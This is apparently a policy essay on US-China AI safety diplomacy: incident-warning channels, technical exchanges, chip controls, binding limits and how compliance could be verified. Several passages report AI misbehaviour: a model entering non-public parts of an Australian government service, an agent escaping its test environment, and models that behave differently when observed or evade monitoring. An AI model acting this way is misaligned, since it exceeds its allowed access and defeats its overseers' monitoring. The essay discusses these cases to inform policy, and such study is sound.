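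In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing sees two weaknesses in the unofficial meetings. The first is that most knowledge of frontier risks is in companies and universities, while only governments can make policy or manage a crisis. The second is that researchers worry taking part could make it harder for them to travel later. If the most knowledgeable people stay away for that reason, the governments lose a source of advice.

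### Warnings, and what Cold War hotlines could and couldn't do

In the spring of 2026, an AI error nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, according to CNN reporting summarized in the Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Huxiu, 2026). Analysts at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to study the cargo ship, which was in the Middle East. The chatbot's report stated that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN had four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

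An incident channel might not have prevented this. Bessent describes it as a way for each government to warn the other about its own models, and the Americans didn't know that the chatbot was wrong. The channel would have helped more if the Americans could have used it to ask Beijing about the ship, though they might not have believed the answer. It would have been most useful if the boarding had gone ahead, because a quick explanation might have stopped the two militaries from escalating.

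Xiao makes the same argument about cyberattacks. If an AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company during a test, Beijing may have only hours to decide whether the United States meant to attack. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during training and evaluation in June 2026. Australia is a US ally and was unlikely to suspect an attack, but China would have been much more likely to suspect one.

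The United States and the Soviet Union built channels for this kind of danger. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some messages between the leaders took about half a day to arrive, so the two countries set up a direct teletype link the next year. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. A 1972 agreement set rules for warships that followed each other at close range, and naval officers met every year to review complaints. None of these agreements reduced either side's weapons or ships, but they were useful because neither country wanted to start a war by mistake.

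AI incidents are harder to handle this way. Everyone can recognize a nuclear explosion or a collision between two destroyers, but a company may not notice an intruding AI agent for weeks. The models belong to private companies rather than to the governments that owned the warheads. Incidents are also far more common. Huxiu cites the British research group CLTR, which recorded 306 cases of AI slipping out of control in July 2026, about ten a day. If each government reported all its cases, the officials on duty would soon stop reading the reports.

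The channel therefore needs a threshold for alerts, and the two governments haven't announced one. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that they also haven't said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cites a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article in which Christopher LaRoche says that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. According to Huxiu, the hardest question is who decides whether an incident threatens national security, since China won't accept a definition that Washington writes alone.

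Chan proposes starting with "selective sharing", in which each side would pass on limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and the two would work out detailed duties later. Xiao would begin with named emergency contacts at the relevant agencies. Both ideas are sensible because neither has to wait for a definition, but without a duty to report, the two sides could easily leave the channel unused.

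Governments often keep quiet when they most need to speak. The Soviet Union announced the 1986 Chernobyl accident only after a Swedish power plant detected the radiation two days later. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defense minister refused a call from the US defense secretary. A new US-China channel for AI warnings could fail in the same way, so the United States should make use of any warning it receives but never assume that silence means nothing has happened.

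Sending a warning also has a drawback. If American officials tell Beijing that an AI agent has found a way into a common banking program, they reveal that the program has a flaw. They could withhold the details until companies had fixed it, as security researchers usually do, and still say that the intrusion was an accident.

The US government can't warn anyone about an incident it doesn't know about, so this part of diplomacy depends most directly on domestic rules. The state laws already require incident reports, but these go to state officials and can arrive up to 15 days later. A federal law requiring developers to report within a day any incident affecting foreign networks would make the channel much more useful and cost a company very little compared with testing.

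### Sharing safety methods without giving away an advantage

MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to become a regular exchange of technical practice. Specialists would compare how they test whether models can help with hacking or weapons, how they find errors that could damage critical infrastructure, and how they keep models inside safe environments. Neither side would have to give anything up. Matt Sheehan calls this approach "parallel" because each country would adopt a method only if it thought it worthwhile.

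The United States would gain from safer Chinese models even if Americans never bought them. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so a criminal in any country can download one, and CAISI found it easy to get around DeepSeek's safeguards. If American researchers found a way to keep safeguards working after someone modifies a model, the United States would probably be safer if Moonshot used it too. MacCarthy and Schonander warn against using the talks to push China away from open models, which Beijing would see as an attempt to hold back its companies.

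Many critics worry that technical talks would leak know-how. Their concern is reasonable because safety research can also make models more useful, as it did with the training method behind today's chatbots. A tester who explains how to draw out a model's full hacking ability also shows others how to make a model better at hacking.

The United States has refused to share safety technology for this reason before. In the early 1990s, China asked for help with the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The Clinton administration turned it down, partly because the locks could have revealed too much about American warhead design.

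Much AI safety work is already public, and officials can choose topics that reveal little sensitive information. Sheehan suggests evaluating the risk of losing control of a model, testing models that behave differently when they detect that they are being observed, and building sandboxes, which are closed environments designed to contain a model. Better sandboxes wouldn't make Chinese models more capable. A reasonable rule would be to freely share methods for containing models, share only outlines of methods for measuring dangerous abilities, and keep training methods and model weights out of the talks.

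Sending the right people to the talks would also help. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumor that China might send Cai Qi, one of the most senior members of the Communist Party. They want Washington to send someone equally senior, along with people who understand the technology, so that the talks don't turn out like the ones in Geneva.

If Chinese regulators adopted tests like the American ones, Chinese developers would bear some of the same costs, which would weaken the argument that American rules give China an advantage. Congress couldn't count on this, because countries acting in parallel make no promises to each other. A domestic testing law would be one way to give CAISI the skilled staff and well-developed tests it would need to have much to offer.

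### Chips, trade and distrust

Skeptics also suspect that China will use safety talks to get advanced chips. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's top requests in September. But the United States kept chip controls out of the New York meeting and was tightening them again around the time of the Shenzhen summit, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). So far, there is little sign that Beijing has obtained chips by cooperating on safety.

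Some supporters of tighter chip controls are comfortable with the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants the largest possible American lead but says stricter controls wouldn't rule out cooperation on safety. Like them, he wants chips kept off the agenda.

AI talks may be hard to keep separate from trade talks because Bessent and He handle both. The September summit that produced the AI channel also extended a trade truce by two months and moved forward tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An official eager for a trade deal might accept a useless AI agreement to get it, or overlook violations of an existing one. A separate team for AI would reduce that temptation.

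The United States loses time by talking with China only if American developers slow down during the talks, and they haven't. The related worry, that China will talk in order to gain time, would be justified if Congress made developers wait for an agreement that Beijing had no intention of signing.

Each government has reasons to doubt the other's motives. In April 2026 the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of stealing from American AI laboratories on an industrial scale (Reuters, *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models*, 2026). Xiao notes that Bessent later raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned the model internally. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times say Washington asked for talks only because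 it fears losing the AI race.

Xiao advises both countries not to impose new sanctions just before a meeting. Washington did impose them in November, and the leaders met anyway, perhaps because Beijing cared more about tariffs than AI.

Talks can also stop for reasons unrelated to AI. More than two years passed between the Geneva meeting and the next official one, largely because the American government changed. China's leadership is more stable, but it suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Regular meetings between specialists would be less likely to be interrupted this way than talks that depend on Bessent or on Trump's friendship with Xi, though either government could still cancel them.

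### China's proposals for global governance

China wants more than a bilateral channel. In September a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether Beijing now shared the American preference for narrow safety alerts. Guo replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The Trump administration wants to avoid that. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed the dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

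In July 2026 China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Roytburg reports that its 29 member countries include no major Western democracy. China presents the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", an apparent reference to American chip controls.

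The organization is more of a commercial challenge to the United States than a way to control frontier AI, because most of the leading developers outside China are in countries that haven't joined. Its members may adopt Chinese models and technical standards along with the organization's principles. So far, the United States has responded with an export program and a refusal to discuss global rules, which gives a government in Africa or South Asia little reason to side with it on safety.

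The two countries also mean different things by "safety". Xi says AI must always remain under human control, which American safety researchers would support, but China's domestic rules also require models to give politically correct answers. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) ask who would decide what "safe" means in a global agreement and warn that it could limit speech protected by the First Amendment. Their concern is a good reason to keep censorship and bias out of any agreement, but it is a weaker objection to talking about biological weapons, which neither government wants terrorists to have.

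### Agreeing on limits

Some members of Congress want to go much further than the administration. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and 16 colleagues wrote to Trump before the September summit, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They asked for a formal agreement covering standards for development and testing, oversight of models, human control of autonomous systems, and technology to check that both sides comply. McGuire favors tough chip controls but also wants an agreement that would place some limits on China's AI development and modest ones on America's.

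Binding limits on both countries would best address opponents' fear that American rules help China. If both countries had to hold back a model that failed the same hacking test, an American company that obeyed the rule would lose much less of its competitive position. Binding limits would also require the United States to reveal more than other forms of cooperation would, since China would want proof that American laboratories were complying.

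Other supporters of talks think this is premature. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose aiming for a binding treaty or even shared norms, and say red lines could come later if trust improves. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings event that arms control was the wrong framework for now, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate. He prefers to start with standards and guidelines.

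Dario Amodei suggested to the Security Council in September that countries begin with small agreements all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then develop ways to check each other's commitments. Countries would give up little by agreeing to such a ban, because a treaty already prohibits biological weapons. The ban would be more useful if it also required developers to test whether their models could help someone make these weapons.

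McBride and Thierer reject all binding agreements. They argue that countries cheat when they feel threatened, that authoritarian governments would never be bound, and that rivals would use American restraint to catch up or pull ahead. But they call dialogue on AI safety "wise".

Two past agreements give them some support. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in the world. In 2015 Xi promised President Obama that China would not steal trade secrets by hacking. Security companies saw fewer Chinese attacks for a while, although the decline had started before the promise. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

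But a broken promise does more damage under some agreements than others. If China fails to send a warning, the United States is about as well off as it would have been without a channel, as long as it has kept up its own precautions. The United States would lose part of its lead, however, if China broke a limit on frontier models while American companies obeyed it. McBride and Thierer's argument is therefore convincing about limits that nobody can check, but it gives little reason to avoid warnings or technical exchanges.

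The United States would also need domestic law to carry out its side of an agreement. Trump can't make OpenAI honor a promise he made in Shenzhen unless a statute gives the government that power. The FRONTIER Act's suspension orders are temporary, so a longer limit on training or release would need another law.

China has reason to doubt American promises too. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so it would depend on Republican votes. A president can make an agreement without the Senate, but the next president can abandon it, as Trump abandoned Obama's nuclear deal with Iran in 2018.

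The risk to either country depends on how soon it could catch the other cheating. Suppose both agreed to stop developing more capable models for six months, but China secretly carried on at its usual pace. An American lead of seven months would shrink to one. If the United States discovered the cheating after two months and started again at once, it would still be five months ahead.

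## Whether limits agreed with a rival could be verified

In the last example, the United States keeps most of its lead because it discovers China's cheating after two months. Discovering it that soon would depend on verification, which means checking that the other party is keeping the agreement. During the Cold War, the United States could count Soviet missile silos by satellite, but satellites cannot show what a data center is computing.

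*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the think tank RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a country used its declared chips as it said it did, and that it has no large undeclared collection of chips. Many different rules would involve these same tasks. For example, a cap on the size of training runs and a duty to test models for weapons risks both require establishing which models, data and code ran on which chips.

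### Counting and locating chips

Inspectors would start by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure no chips are removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think countries could do this immediately if they let the inspectors in.

Finding undeclared chips is harder. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centers, because few companies make advanced chips and a hidden site may be difficult to detect. This plan is less practical now that China makes so many of its own chips, because inspectors would also need access to Chinese chip factories.

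Chips could also report their own location. A server in a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers. A slow reply can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can seem nearer only if someone copies its secret key to another device. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting that key the main security problem, and solving it would probably require chips that are harder to tamper with.

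### Accounting for computing time

Inspectors also need to know what the chips were used for. A data center's operator could keep a record of the chips' work and use it to show that they had too little time left for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a center has 100,000 chips that each do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what a good operator gets from an Nvidia H100. A forbidden training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours, or nearly everything the center can do in a month. If inspectors can confirm 95% of the center's work, 3.6 million chip-hours a month remain unconfirmed, and a run confined to those hours would take 19 months.

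But twenty such centers could pool their unexplained time and finish the training run in a month. Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods of distributed training, which spreads a run across many sites, make this easier. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor sites with only a few thousand chips.

One way to prevent pooling is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange corrections to it. For a model with a trillion parameters, one round of corrections can be about two terabytes, while a page of text for a customer takes a few kilobytes. A group of 128 chips with fast internal connections and a very slow link to the outside could therefore serve customers but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Slow links wouldn't stop a country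 from using those chips to run AIs that do research, though.

### Checking the work without seeing the model

Neither government will hand its best models to the other's inspectors, so they need a way to check the register without reading everything in it. The usual proposal relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from files. A file's hash changes if anyone alters the file, but it doesn't reveal what the file contains. The data center would give inspectors hashes of its work as it went along. Later, the inspectors would pick entries at random, and the operator would have to produce the originals at a secure facility, which would re-run the work to check that it matches. If 1% of the entries were false, checking 300 random entries would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one false entry.

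The facility is the difficult part, because both countries would have to trust it not to leak their secrets. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". The operator could also leave work out of the register. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would hash everything entering or leaving a data center, so that the results of secret work couldn't get out unrecorded. The device wouldn't need a processor that both sides trust, but the two countries would still need a facility for checking the data. Cankaya and colleagues have specified the design and expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

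Electrical measurements could provide a separate check, since chips draw power in different patterns when training a model than when answering questions. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from one Nvidia H200 chip. Monitoring 100,000 chips whose owner is trying to disguise their work would be much harder, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would be enough against a determined government.

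Inspectors could test a finished model without seeing its weights by using security features that some Nvidia chips already have. These features can restrict a chip to running code that both sides have approved, and can hide the data from both. The inspectors would also have to confirm that the country was using the same model they had tested, perhaps by comparing hashes of the weights. But existing chips may not withstand an attack by a major government, and a bad test is of little use even if it is run securely.

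### Interviews, whistleblowers and spies

A secret AI project needs people, and some of them may reveal it. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to work well. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

Whistleblowers are less likely to expose a secret project if fewer people work on it. If each person has a 0.2% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63% with 500 people but under 10% with 50. This problem is growing because AI now does much of the work at leading laboratories, which may allow a secret project to use fewer people. Whistleblowing is likely to work better in the United States than in China, where someone who told foreign inspectors about a government project could expect a long prison sentence.

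Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other country's permission. But they may be unwilling to explain how they know about one, which makes it hard to convince anyone else.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Possible now, with access | Misses undeclared sites |
| Chips that report their location | Proposed; needs more secure chips | Someone could copy a chip's key |
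| Slow links between groups of chips | Proposed; mostly existing technology | Doesn't limit the use of finished models |
| Power and current sensors | Early laboratory work | Operators can disguise their work |
| Hashing and re-running work | Designs | Needs a facility both sides trust |
| Testing models inside secure chips | Basic technology on sale | Governments may be able to break it |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Possible now | Small, loyal teams |

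### How much repeated inspections help

A weak inspection can still be useful if inspectors repeat it. If each inspection has a 30% chance of catching a violation, five independent inspections have about an 83% chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.7⁵).

Whether that deters cheating depends on how the gain from success compares with the penalty for getting caught. With an 83% chance of getting caught, a country benefits on average from cheating only if the gain is more than about five times as large as the penalty. A government that believes "whoever wins AI wins" might think the gain is that large.

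Inspections are rarely independent, because a method of hiding a violation from one may work against the others. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the violator has a hiding place inspectors will never find. If there is no such place, each inspection has an independent 50% chance of catching the violation. Overall, one inspection would then catch it 30% of the time and five would catch it 58% of the time, but further inspections could never raise the chance above 60%.

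Baker and colleagues propose verifying limits through six "largely independent" layers: features inside chips, devices on the network, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and spying. If each had a 30% chance of detecting a violation and they were fully independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is 88%. The technical layers differ enough that one trick probably wouldn't defeat them all. But whistleblowers, interviews and human spies all depend partly on the loyalty of the people who know about the violation, so a country could defeat all three by choosing those people carefully.

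A fast breakout, in which a country breaks the limit and quickly gains a large advantage, leaves less time for detection. The 83% chance of detection assumes monthly inspections and a violation that takes five months. The chance falls to 51% if the violation takes two months and 30% if it takes one. AI that speeds up research could shorten the time a violation takes. The other country also needs time to respond. If Washington took two months to examine the evidence and restart its own program, only the first three inspections in a five-month violation would come early enough, and the chance that they would catch it is 66%.

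More inspections also mean more false alarms. If each inspection has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a violation, five inspections have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm. An agreement between two governments that distrust each other might not survive many false alarms.

### Limiting compute

Compute is the easiest thing to limit because inspectors can count chips, but it is becoming a worse measure of what a model can do. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on frontier AI assumed progress would come from larger runs of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers were already moving toward models that reason for longer. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that some kinds of training improve a model much more than others for the same amount of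 compute.

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year had each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and in many cases far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Epoch AI's list of models above that threshold, which left Anthropic out, may therefore have been more accurate than it seemed. Lower computing requirements also make verification harder. If a frontier model needs only 10²⁵ operations, the data center in the earlier example could use its unexplained time to train one in about two months instead of 19.

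### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

OpenAI suggests a limit tied more closely to a model's intelligence. On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman want common rules so that careful companies don't fall behind. They say that in September, after an agent escaped its test environment, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost".

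They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2, and better models have lower scores. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 0.69 for a perplexity of 2.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's scores and argued for using them in shared safety standards. He expects models to gain major new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. Under his proposal, developers would stop at an agreed limit until they reached a safety research milestone, such as a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning.

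A developer could reach a limit like this quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.7 to 0.68 would take OpenAI 11 months at the old rate but less than seven weeks at the new one, so the whole drop could easily happen between twice-yearly inspections.

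Different companies' scores aren't directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces, or tokens, than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.9 and 0.69, and only the second seems to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would mostly fix this.

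### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the proposal in December and published the company's loss figures, but argued that using loss as a limit has three drawbacks.

It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practice tasks and receive feedback. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan used:

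| OpenAI model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan's second objection is that developers could, at almost no cost, change how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. His third is that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. He would add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures.

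Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that developers could game a perplexity limit. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but subtler changes might be hard to distinguish from honest research. The three still think the limit would be better than nothing, partly because developers could improve it later.

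Larsen and colleagues also want to limit research on better training methods, because they worry about fast breakout. If developers kept finding such methods while the limit stopped them from using them, a company that broke the agreement could apply them all at once and quickly get close to where it would have been without the limit. Limits on research would be much harder to check, because a new method can be described in an email.

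Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Congress could manage these gaps among American companies by appointing an auditor, but they are most of the problem in an agreement between the United States and China. Perplexity and Kaplan's measures track danger better than chip counts do, but an inspector needs access to the actual model to measure them, and a government could present a weaker one. An agreement would probably need both capability tests for declared models and chip counts to make undeclared models difficult to train.

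### Arms control that worked and failed

The 1972 SALT I agreement froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers. Each country could verify the freeze by satellite because silos are large and take a long time to build. But the agreement didn't limit warheads, so both countries put several on each missile and their arsenals kept growing. A cap on pretraining could fail in the same way if developers did more reinforcement learning.

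Inspectors did better under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The total ban helped because finding even one missile would prove a violation. Inspections ended in 2001 as planned. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019.

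Under the New START treaty of 2010, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads while covers hid the design, so they could check the weapon without learning how it worked. Hashes and secure chips are meant to allow similar checks on AI, but confirming what a computer program did is much harder than counting covered objects.

Iraq is the most worrying precedent for AI. International inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites in the 1980s while it ran a secret weapons program, partly in other buildings at a site they were visiting. They discovered the program's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then agreed on stronger inspection powers, but these applied only in countries that accepted them.

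Detection doesn't always stop a violation, either. In 1992, inspectors' samples contradicted North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had produced. North Korea refused further access and tested a bomb in 2006.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited the country's centrifuges and enriched uranium so that it would need at least a year to make enough material for one bomb, which gave other countries time to respond. An equivalent AI agreement would limit how many chips a country could quickly combine for training, as well as how it used them. That would be a much larger concession than a promise to test models, and American companies would have to make it too.

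### Building the tools before an agreement

Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they examined need years of research. In late 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor for existing chips in less than two years. But in mid-2025, Baker and colleagues listed suitable network taps, sensors and tamper-proof enclosures among the things that still needed to be developed or found. Research on these tools would cost very little compared with a new data center, and it wouldn't slow American developers.

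Even without a treaty, an American regulator could use the same tools to check whether a developer had tested the model it actually released. Baker and colleagues add that if Washington could verify how foreign customers used American chips, it might replace some export bans with narrower rules, and American companies could sell more. But Beijing is unlikely to accept monitors that only Americans had examined, so Chinese engineers would need to inspect the designs and try to break them before either country relied on them.
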